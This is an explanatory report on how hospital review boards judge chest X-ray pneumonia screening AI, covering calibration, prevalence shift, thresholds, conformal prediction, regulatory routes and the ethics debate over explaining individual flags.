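# Explaining a pneumonia screening model to a hospital ethics board: what counts as an adequate explanation for approval

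## How a pneumonia screening model comes before a hospital board

Pneumonia is an infection that fills air spaces in the lung with fluid, and a chest X-ray is usually the first image a doctor orders to check for it. The fluid shows up as a pale patch, which radiologists call consolidation. Several companies sell software that searches X-rays for these patches, and radiology has taken up such software faster than the rest of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,430 records of AI devices authorised up to the end of 2025, and 1,094 of them went through its radiology panel, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release on a count by Pouyan Golshani and Mary S. Joseph.

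A hospital that wants to use one of these products in everyday care will often submit it to an internal committee. Some hospitals call this committee an ethics board, others an AI board or an AI governance committee. This report calls all of them review boards. The board's members and the doctors who will use the product have to work out what they need explained before they agree to it. That depends a good deal on what the software does with a chest X-ray.

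### From film to flag

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The software feeds this grid to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Early steps multiply small patches of the image by weights to pick out edges and textures. Later steps combine those results into larger patterns, and the last step adds everything up into a single number, z. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z into the confidence score for pneumonia, which lies between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

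An algorithm sets the weights during training. Developers run the network on many thousands of films already labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. People call these models opaque because developers can print out every weight and still be unable to tell a doctor, in clinical terms, why one film scored 0.83. The score can be read as a probability only if testing has shown that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the films scored 0.8 show pneumonia.

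The software next compares the score with a threshold and, if the score reaches it, flags the film for a clinician. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for hChestXR, a product sold in Europe that looks for seven findings. Pneumonia is not one of them. The closest is "consolidation/opacity", and the doctor decides whether a patch of consolidation is an infection. For each finding, the software gives a yes or no at a factory threshold of 0.50, draws a box around the suspicious area, and sends the marked image with some standard text to the hospital's image archive. Basar and colleagues did not have the scores behind these answers, so they could not check calibration, and neither can a hospital that receives only the yes or no.

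*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes an emergency department where the AI report arrived after a median of four minutes. The study excluded 19 of its 1,075 patients because the AI output was missing or had failed, so staff also need to know whether a film has no flag because the model found nothing or because it produced no result.

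### What the performance figures mean

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's emergency department takes chest X-rays of 10,000 different patients a year, and 500 of them (5%) have pneumonia. A company offers the hospital a model with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the software flags. At this hospital, it would flag 450 of the 500 patients with pneumonia and miss 50. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the software does not flag. A doctor who sees a flag also needs to know how likely that patient is to have pneumonia, which neither figure gives. The positive predictive value does, because it is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It falls as the disease becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and when 5% of patients have pneumonia it is far lower than most people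 would guess from the other two figures.

Vendors also quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for software that prioritises scans with suspected lesions mentions an AUROC above 0.95. The AUROC measures how well the model ranks images, independent of any threshold, so two hospitals could run the same model with the same AUROC and miss very different numbers of patients because one set the threshold higher.

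Basar and colleagues ran hChestXR on films from 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria and compared its results with CT scans, which show the lungs in much more detail. For consolidation, sensitivity was 77% and specificity 82%. The positive predictive value was 49% overall, but it ranged from 7% at one hospital to 72% at another, and the share of patients with visible consolidation ranged from 4.7% to 27.8%. Every patient in the study had needed a CT scan, so the group was probably sicker than an ordinary emergency queue, and the 49% can't be assumed to hold there. The spread between hospitals is more useful to a board than the overall figure, because all four used the same product at the same threshold.

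Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends partly on what the clinic can handle. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes of a chest X-ray tool with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that developers have to adapt the tool's threshold, function, medical focus and explanations to the place where it is used.

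### Three jobs for the same software

Depending on how the hospital uses the software, a missed pneumonia may cause a short delay or mean that no human ever looks at the X-ray.

The most modest use of the software is to move flagged films towards the top of the radiologists' queue. Under the US regulation for triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, the software may not remove any case from the queue or mark a particular spot on the image, and ordinary reading remains the default for every film. A review board that insisted on a picture showing the reason for each flag would therefore rule out software in this class. At the invented hospital, a radiologist would still read the films of the 50 missed patients, though perhaps later than before, because flagged films would be read first.

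Software can also act as a second reader, marking suspicious areas while the clinician interprets the film. A separate US regulation, also on FindLaw, covers products that direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image. In September 2026 the FDA cleared one such product from DeepHealth, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The clinician still looks at every film but may look less carefully, accepting a false mark or relaxing over an unmarked film, a tendency known as automation bias.

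Clearing normal films without a human reading is the riskiest job, because no later step would catch a mistake. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested how a commercial product would sort normal films from abnormal ones at five NHS sites in the UK. The trial was silent, meaning that the software processed real patients' films but its results played no part in their care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, about a fifth. Its sensitivity for abnormal films was 97% and its specificity only 35%, so it caught nearly all the abnormal films but would also have sent most normal ones to a radiologist.

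Expert review of the disagreements found 31 clinically important misses, which Storey and colleagues give as 0.05% of all films. If nobody were to read the 12,422 films that the software called normal, it would be fairer to give the misses as a share of those films, which is about one in 400. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often radiologists miss such things themselves and how long patients now wait for a report. The trial's suggestion was to give these films lower priority, not to leave them unread.

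Some developers aim for full automation. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is built to report normal films by itself when its confidence is high, and UK researchers compared it with 82,761 clinical reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. But the radiologist Warren Gefter argued in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that autonomous reading would need continuous, real-time checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. He said reliable checks do not yet exist.

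### Who decides what

A regulator decides whether a company may sell the product for a stated purpose. In the US most of this software goes through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In its clearance letter for SmartChest, a triage product from Milvue, the FDA found the device substantially equivalent for the uses the company listed. In the European Union the product needs a CE mark, which British hospitals also accept.

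Neither is a finding that the product works at a particular hospital. Cairns, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, cite an earlier survey of 100 AI tools with CE marks, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. People in hospitals do mistake a CE mark for such a finding. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people, most of them radiology staff in the US and UK. One clinical scientist described a radiologist, at a hospital that had already put some tools into use, who had taken the CE mark as proof that a tool would work on local patients.

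A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, has the different task of protecting people who take part in studies or whose records researchers use. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a US health system where the IRB exempted an imaging AI project from review because the researchers used past scans from which they had removed patients' identities. A separate steering committee of radiologists and IT staff governed the deployment. The IRB's decision covered the research, not whether doctors should rely on the tool.

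That leaves the hospital's own committee to approve routine use. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's council approved in 2026, sets out how such a group should work. At least one member should be a physician qualified to read the images without the AI. A "clinical champion" brings the request for a new model but does not sit on the group, and members should have no stake in the product. The hospital should agree what performance it will accept before testing the model on local data. A committee that sees the results first could set its standard to fit them. The document is guidance and states that it is not a legal standard of care.

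Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large NHS trust in the north of England, has a board much like this. Cairns and colleagues, who work there, list its members as radiologists, radiographers, clinical scientists, emergency and acute-medicine doctors, AI researchers, managers, and IT and governance staff. The board meets monthly and is advised by a linked group of ten patients and members of the public. It scores each product on a matrix of criteria, including performance, legal compliance and ethics, and uses the total to choose which products to examine further. The trust has also built a "sandbox", a copy of its imaging system cut off from patient care, where staff can try a product on de-identified local films. This is one form of local validation, testing the model on the hospital's own patients and equipment before it affects anyone's treatment. Cairns and colleagues write that there is no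 consensus on what scores a product must reach in such testing, and that the trust is still developing its own thresholds.

At UCI Health in California, vendors first fill in a long questionnaire on data privacy, bias and the transparency of the algorithm, and IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers review the answers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* Proposals that pass go to a committee that includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, lawyers, and compliance and operations leaders.

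One radiologist in the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many NHS trusts still have no AI committee and do not know who should sit on one. Where committees exist, accounts of their power differ. Some of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said a product must have the committee's approval. Another said their committee seldom rejects proposals and mostly sends them back for better justification, partly because it fears that colleagues would bypass it after an outright rejection.

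### Who asks for an explanation, and of what

The review board wants to know whether the hospital should use this model to screen its own patients for pneumonia. Its members will never see most of the films. They need to know how the model performs across thousands of cases, including which patient groups and scanner types it does badly on.

A clinician with a flagged film wants to know whether the flag is right. The American College of Radiology expects clinicians to also understand what input the model needs, what its output means, and how image quality, patient characteristics and disease frequency affect its performance. It encourages manufacturers to supply confidence scores, where regulation allows, and information on how the model reached its output.

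Patients ask whether software read their X-ray, whether a doctor also looked at it, and who made the decision. The patient representatives at Leeds also worried about who owns the data and which companies can see it. There is little agreement on what hospitals should tell patients without being asked. The College encourages openness with patients even where no rule requires it. A few of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed wanted hospitals to tell patients about the AI, one by asking for explicit consent and another through a line in the discharge summary.

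"Explanation" can refer to two different things. An explanation of one prediction identifies what in a single film raised the score to, say, 0.83. An explanation of the whole model describes its general behaviour, such as which image features usually raise the score and whether some of them have nothing to do with disease. A good explanation of one film's score may not help explain how the model behaves in general. Likewise, a doctor who knows that the model tends to perform poorly on blurred images still has to decide about a particular patient.

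Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to an opaque model after it has made its prediction. The best-known example in radiology is the heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image contributed to the score, according to the procedure. Because separate software produces the overlay, it can misrepresent how the model reached that score. The boxes that hChestXR draws, by contrast, are part of the product's answer. They show where the finding is supposed to be but do not explain how the network arrived at it.

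An interpretable model doesn't need a second procedure to explain its score, because it is built so that people can read the steps from image to score. One such design scores a few named findings, such as consolidation or fluid around the lung, then adds up those scores using weights that anyone can inspect. A radiologist who disagrees with the final score can look for the step that went wrong, and may find that the model scored a rib's shadow as consolidation.

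## Why a confidence score alone is not enough

The formula at the end of the network converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1, so the score always looks like a probability. A clinician who sees 0.80 beside a flag will naturally read it as an 80% chance that the patient has pneumonia, but nothing in how the network produces the score guarantees that this reading is correct.

### What training does to the score

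Any link between scores and real frequencies has to come from training. For each training film, the algorithm calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the right answer. On a film with pneumonia, a score of 0.80 gives a penalty of 0.22 and a score of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01. With unlimited films, the average penalty would be lowest when the scores matched the true frequencies. With a limited set, a large network eventually sorts nearly all the films correctly, and the algorithm can then lower the penalty further by pushing the scores towards 0 and 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues traced the overconfidence of modern networks partly to this effect. Smaller networks from about 2005 had mostly been well calibrated.

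Errors in the training labels can also make a confidence score misleading. The large public collections of chest X-rays take most of their labels from software that searches radiologists' reports for names of diseases. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The software labelled that X-ray as pneumonia. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the software's label, so even a well-calibrated score may not be the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

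### Checking scores against diagnoses

To check calibration, testers run the model on labelled films it has not seen, sort the films into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of films in that bin that show pneumonia. The figures below come from an invented test on 1,000 films, 50 of them from patients with pneumonia.

| Score | Films | Average score | With pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
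|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 780 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 45 | 0.50 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 45 | 0.70 | 10 | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 26 | 52% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of patients with pneumonia in each bin against the bin's average score. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. All five points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident.

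The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Testers take the gap between average score and observed share in each bin, multiply it by the fraction of all films in that bin, and add up the results:

ECE = Σ (films in bin ÷ all films) × |average score − share with pneumonia|

For this test the ECE is 0.034 + 0.020 + 0.018 + 0.022 + 0.019, or about 0.11. It is low despite a gap of 0.48 in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, because 78% of the films are in the lowest bin, where the model gives healthy patients low scores. A board should therefore ask for the diagram as well as the ECE, and for the number of films in each bin, which the diagram does not show. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses a variant of the ECE in which every bin holds about the same number of films, because the ordinary version can be unreliable when most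 scores are low.

Good calibration doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.05 would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help identify who has pneumonia. The Brier skill score compares a model's squared errors with those of this kind of uniform guess. It would be 0 for this model and 1 for a perfect one.

If the scores are miscalibrated, developers can correct them without retraining the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every z by one number, T. With T = 2, a z of 2 becomes 1 and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.73. A T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, so it can also move all the scores up or down together. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share observed in its bin, which would turn 0.70 in the table into 0.22.

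All these methods need labelled films, and Guo and colleagues assume that those films come from the same population as the films the model will be used on. A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere can't assume this.

### The same model with fewer sick patients

At the invented hospital from the previous section, the model correctly flags 450 of the 500 patients with pneumonia. Because its specificity is 85%, it also flags 15% of the 9,500 patients without pneumonia, which is 1,425 people. Of the 1,875 patients flagged, 450 have pneumonia, so the positive predictive value is 24% and about three in four flags are false alarms.

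The table repeats the calculation for a clinic where pneumonia is rarer and a ward where it is common, again with 10,000 patients each.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1,485 | 10 | 6% |
| 5% | 450 | 1,425 | 50 | 24% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 | 60% |

Sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. Basar and colleagues found that hChestXR's positive predictive value for consolidation ranged from 7% to 72% across four hospitals. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their overall values, differences in prevalence alone would have produced a range of about 17% to 62%. Specificity varied from 73% to 92% and sensitivity from 43% to 86%, although one hospital had only 14 patients with visible consolidation, so the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

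Prevalence also changes what a single score means. Suppose a developer calibrated a model on patients of whom 30% had pneumonia, and a hospital uses it where the figure is 5%. The correction is easiest in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the film. They are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, at the developer's site, where prevalence is 30%, and 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, at this hospital, where it is 5%. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4. Multiplying 4 by the ratio of the prior odds, 0.053/0.43, gives odds of 0.49, or a probability of about 0.33. Among patients whose films score 0.80, about one in three would have pneumonia at this hospital, compared with four in five at the developer's site, even if the images and the model were the same.

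The model in the invented test of 1,000 films has this problem. Its scores would have been about right at 30% prevalence. The correction lowers a score of 0.70 to 0.22 and a score of 0.90 to 0.53, close to the shares in the table.

The correction assumes that films of patients with pneumonia vary in the same way at both hospitals, and that films of patients without it do too. In the example, the film multiplied the odds of pneumonia by about 9, from 0.43 to 4, and the correction applies the same factor at the new hospital. If patients there arrive earlier in their illness, with fainter patches, or if staff take more films with portable machines at the bedside, the same score may be weaker evidence of pneumonia than it was at the first hospital, and adjusting for prevalence will not fix that.

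Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect of changing prevalence alone. They trained networks for 30 medical imaging tasks, including several on X-rays, and tested them on sets in which some classes were up to ten times as common as others. Calibration error grew as the class proportions moved away from the balanced set used in development. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a constant T, did not fix this on its own, partly because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the prevalence. Adding a constant to z and reweighting the calibration images to match the new prevalence kept the error close to zero.

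Godau and colleagues' method needs only an estimate of disease prevalence at the new hospital, not labelled films from it. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, which guaranteed the method's assumption that disease looks the same in both sets. Godau and colleagues still consider validation on real data from the new site essential. Of the 53 publications they examined that had used the same image collections, only one mentioned recalibration.

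### What happens to scores at a real new hospital

When a model moves between hospitals, the patients, machines and labels all change at once. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on about 191,000 films from Stanford Hospital in California and tested them on 1,835 films from a Boston hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). The AUROC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points.

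In Boston, the same network had both the lowest calibration error, 0.02 for pneumothorax, and the highest, 0.18 for effusion. A vendor therefore can't use evidence of good calibration for one finding to show good calibration for another. Even for pneumothorax, where its calibration error was low, the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 83%.

Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated both networks on Stanford films before using them in Boston, as a careful vendor might. The calibration error in Boston barely changed, and the average confidence in wrong answers rose for both networks and both conditions, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76. The networks had been slightly underconfident at Stanford, so the recalibration method, temperature scaling, pushed their scores towards 0 and 1, which made their mistakes in Boston look more certain. The Stanford set used for recalibration had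 only 202 films. A larger set might have given a different temperature, but that temperature would still have been fitted to Stanford's patients.

Neither condition is pneumonia, but Rafferty and Rajan included it among the six labels they studied. They trained seven network designs on each of four public collections from the US and Spain, set thresholds using data from the same collection, and applied them unchanged to the other three. In most cases, sensitivity on the other collections was very high and specificity very low. For one network trained on Stanford images, average specificity across the labels fell from 79% on Stanford images to 32% on Boston images.

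Miscalibration, which is how Rafferty and Rajan read this pattern, can't be the whole explanation. The same network's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.56, not far above guessing, so it had also lost most of its ability to rank films, and adjusting the scores would not restore that. By contrast, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that ranking largely held up at new hospitals while thresholds failed. A board can't know in advance whether a model will fail at ranking or only at its thresholds.

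Calibration can also differ within one hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined models built on MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, and all were miscalibrated to some degree. In a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, pneumothorax scores were least reliable on films from one type of X-ray machine. That group also had the fewest patients with the condition, so its calibration curve is the least certain.

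### Prediction sets and abstention

Some newer methods replace the single score with an output that shows more clearly when the model is unsure. The best known is conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible answers. For pneumonia, the set can contain "pneumonia", "no pneumonia", both or neither. The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of patients, for example, will get a set that includes the right answer.

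The guarantee comes from a set of labelled calibration films. For each film, the developer calculates an error, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the true answer. The score for "no pneumonia" is 1 minus the pneumonia score. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and sets the limit at the error about 90% of the way up the list, which is the 900th if there are 999 films. A new patient's set includes every answer whose error would fall within the limit. If the limit is 0.70, an answer needs a score of at least 0.30. A film with a pneumonia score of 0.80 gets "pneumonia" alone, because "no pneumonia" scores only 0.20, and a film with a pneumonia score of 0.50 gets both answers.

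Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, describe how a hospital could act on such sets. It would release patients whose set says only "no disease", flag those whose set says only "disease", and send the rest for ordinary human review. They also show how little the guarantee may mean for the patients who matter most. If a share α of all sets may be wrong and a share π of patients have the disease, the guarantee ensures only that the sets include the disease for at least this share of the sick patients:

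1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative

With α at 10% and π at 5%, the result is negative, so the guarantee does not protect patients with pneumonia. At the invented hospital, it would allow 1,000 wrong sets a year. Only 500 patients there have pneumonia, so the software could release all of them and still meet the guarantee.

One remedy is to set separate limits for patients with and without the disease. This requires enough sick patients in the calibration set. With fewer than nine, the method can meet a 90% guarantee for them only by including "pneumonia" in every prediction set, so it can't release anyone. Li and colleagues had the same shortage among lung cancer patients, about 23% of whom had the event they wanted to predict. Separate limits sent nearly everyone back to human review. A single limit combined with a correction for prevalence reduced review, but partly by releasing patients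 who later had the event.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration films resembling later films. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three medical centres and applied the method to images from two others. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level. It fell again when they kept the original centres and changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new centres restored the coverage.

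In a separate test on skin images, the method met its overall coverage target but covered harmless moles too often and melanoma too rarely. Mehrtens and colleagues also doubt that the sets are very useful for yes-or-no questions, because a set containing both answers shows only that the model is unsure. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, so a small local sample can give poor coverage if the draw is unlucky.

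A simpler option is for the software to leave doubtful films to the doctor. Developers usually assume that the doctor then decides as if there were no software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its prediction, and 55% when the prediction was replaced by a message that the software deferred to them.

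Abstaining brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment when they worked without AI, and 42% when the model abstained. Some may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The extra misses were mostly among clinicians who had not used such tools before. The experiment also favored the software, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and made it withhold every wrong prediction. A real product has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from the same confidence scores that become unreliable at a new hospital.

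### What the score is good for, and what a board still has to find out

A score that is useless as a probability can still rank patients sensibly. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the correction for prevalence normally leave the order unchanged. In the invented test, the 95 films scored above 0.6 are less than a tenth of the total but include 36 of the 50 patients with pneumonia, so a radiologist who read them first would reach most of those patients early. The order can also help staff choose which flags to check first. Chapagai and colleagues found that keeping only the more confident half of one network's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false flags from 57% to 42%.

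The board can't tell what the model relies on from a film's score or from the ranking of films by score. A film can score 0.80 because of a pale patch in the lung, or because of a breathing tube that mostly appears in very ill patients. Both scores could be well calibrated as long as the hospital keeps using tubes in the same way.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups of patients. Suppose 100 films score 0.80, half from fixed machines and half from portable ones. If 48 of the fixed-machine films and 32 of the portable ones show pneumonia, the total is 80 and the calibration looks perfect, but the rate among patients scanned on portable machines is only 64%.

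The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the board thinks missing a pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false flag, the software should flag any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1 in 10, the point where the expected harm from the two mistakes is equal. This rule works only if the score matches the actual chance of pneumonia at that hospital. The vendor's default threshold may reflect different priorities and patients. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) ran an AI system on 15,786 routine films from a Munich university hospital. A radiologist read a sample of 400 for comparison.

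At the default threshold of 0.185, the system caught 53% of outpatients with consolidation suspicious for pneumonia and flagged 18% of all outpatients. Lowering the threshold to 0.044 raised sensitivity to 98% but also raised the share flagged to 70%. For inpatients, a threshold of 0.090 raised sensitivity from 59% to 83% and the share flagged from 34% to 57%. Rudolph and colleagues treat these thresholds as the lowest a hospital could reasonably use. A clinic that used the software to decide which films to read first would gain little if it flagged 70% of them.

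A score also doesn't determine who must act on it. At the hypothetical hospital, the model raises 1,875 flags a year, or about five a day, of which four are false. Someone has to review each flag, including at night, and someone needs the authority to overrule it. The model also fails to flag 50 patients with pneumonia each year, so the hospital has to decide who reads the unflagged X-rays and how soon.

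## The view that every flagged case needs its own explanation

Many ethicists and clinicians argue that every flag should come with an explanation of what in the patient's film raised the score. A doctor who has to accept or overrule a flag can't check a confidence score of 0.83 alone against the film.

### Why a doctor or patient might need reasons

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue from four principles that medical ethicists often use: respecting patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. They call explainability "an ethical prerequisite for systems supporting critical medical decision making".

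Much of their argument concerns responsibility. A doctor who acts on a flag has to answer for the result, such as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. A doctor who doesn't know the reasons for the flag can trust or ignore it but can't examine it. Amann and colleagues worry that some doctors would then follow the software every time to avoid being blamed for overruling it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes an author who asks how anyone can hold doctors responsible while denying them "the epistemic means to live up to this responsibility", meaning the knowledge they would need.

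The problem is most serious when the doctor and the software disagree, for example when a doctor sees clear lungs on a flagged film. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses conflicts in which the doctor can't check the software's result and so can't tell how much weight to give it. Two doctors who disagreed would explain their reasoning, and each might find the other's mistake, as *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out. *The Question Medical AI Can’t Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, similarly says that a doctor who asks a colleague for advice can always ask why. Some early software could answer that question. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that recommended antibiotics, did so by retracing its own calculations.

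Patients also have a claim to an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues from the American Medical Association's code of ethics that doctors can't respect a patient's dignity and autonomy unless they can explain the diagnosis. Patients also need to know what a diagnosis is based on if they want to dispute it. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call the ability to dispute a diagnosis contestability. As Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) summarise the idea in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, patients should be able to find out how the system uses personal data, whether it may be biased, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the decision.

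Only the last of these is about the individual case, and a hospital could supply all four without a heat map. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that patients should be able to question a recommendation and have a human review it. Contestability is therefore a good reason to explain each decision to the patient, but a weaker reason to explain how the network calculated each score.

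Reasons can also expose an error that a risk score alone would not reveal. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues retell a well-known case, first described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. In the training data, hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. Because the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, it could have kept vulnerable patients out of hospital. Seeing asthma listed as a reason for a low score would have given a doctor cause to doubt it, which the score alone would not. To understand the error, the doctor would also have needed to know how the hospitals in the data treated patients with asthma.

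Amann and colleagues accept that explanations mostly help with systematic errors like this one, which affect a whole group of patients. Random errors are much harder to spot, and nobody is likely to look for one when the doctor and the software agree. They also write that doctors will rarely have time to analyze in depth why the software disagrees with them. Explaining each flag also doesn't help patients whose pneumonia the software misses.

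Ethicists remain divided. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time, and Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, also describe the debate as unsettled. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are not necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision. Discussing treatment advice, they reason that a doctor who has other information about the patient can weigh the advice without an explanation, and that a doctor who has none couldn't judge the explanation either.

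Reading an X-ray often falls between these two situations. A junior doctor on a night shift may be unsure whether a faint patch is pneumonia, but would still recognise that a heat map centred on the patient's shoulder makes no sense.

### How much explanation is enough

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues defend a more moderate version of this view. They think an explanation only has to let doctors and patients understand what the model's output means for the patient's care, and that the amount needed depends on the risk. A model that diagnoses nail fungus needs less explaining than one that diagnoses heart attacks. In their example, a model told moles from melanomas very well as long as the photographs were good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the result for a blurred photograph, and understanding the model's mathematics wouldn't change that decision.

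Amann and colleagues also think the explanation needed depends on how the AI is used and the risk involved. They compare AI with a laboratory test, where doctors know in general how the chemistry works but can't explain any single result. That general kind of explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, but for others doctors will need to know which features mattered for the individual patient. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, asks for practical, non-exhaustive explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together, combined with thorough validation in real clinics.

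If the pneumonia software only reorders the reading queue, a radiologist will still read every film, so a general account of how the model behaves and where it does badly would probably be enough on the moderate view. If the software marks suspicious areas for a doctor who is about to decide on treatment, an explanation of the individual flag is more useful. Clearing normal films without a human reading is the hardest use to fit into this scheme. It carries the highest risk and so should need the most explanation, but no doctor would be there to read an explanation before the result took effect, so a board would have to find another way to protect those patients.

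### What clinicians say they want

When researchers ask clinicians, most say they want explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists from eight UK institutions judged how far lung cancers had spread, with advice from a simulated AI system. They were more willing to adopt the system with any of three types of explanation than with none, and said the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its advice. One of the three was a general description of the algorithm, so an explanation didn't have to address a single case to make them more willing to adopt the system.

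Clinicians also prefer some formats of explanation to others. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic medical centres about a model that predicts which ward patients will soon deteriorate. The survey compared scores for how much each measurement contributed to the prediction, counterfactual explanations (changes to the patient's data that would have reversed the prediction), and if-then rules.

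On a scale from −2 to +2, clinicians' average agreement that an explanation had increased their trust was highest for contribution scores, at 0.54, followed by counterfactuals at 0.37 and rules at 0.30. These averages are modest, since a 1 meant "I agree somewhat". Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the most important contributions, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together.

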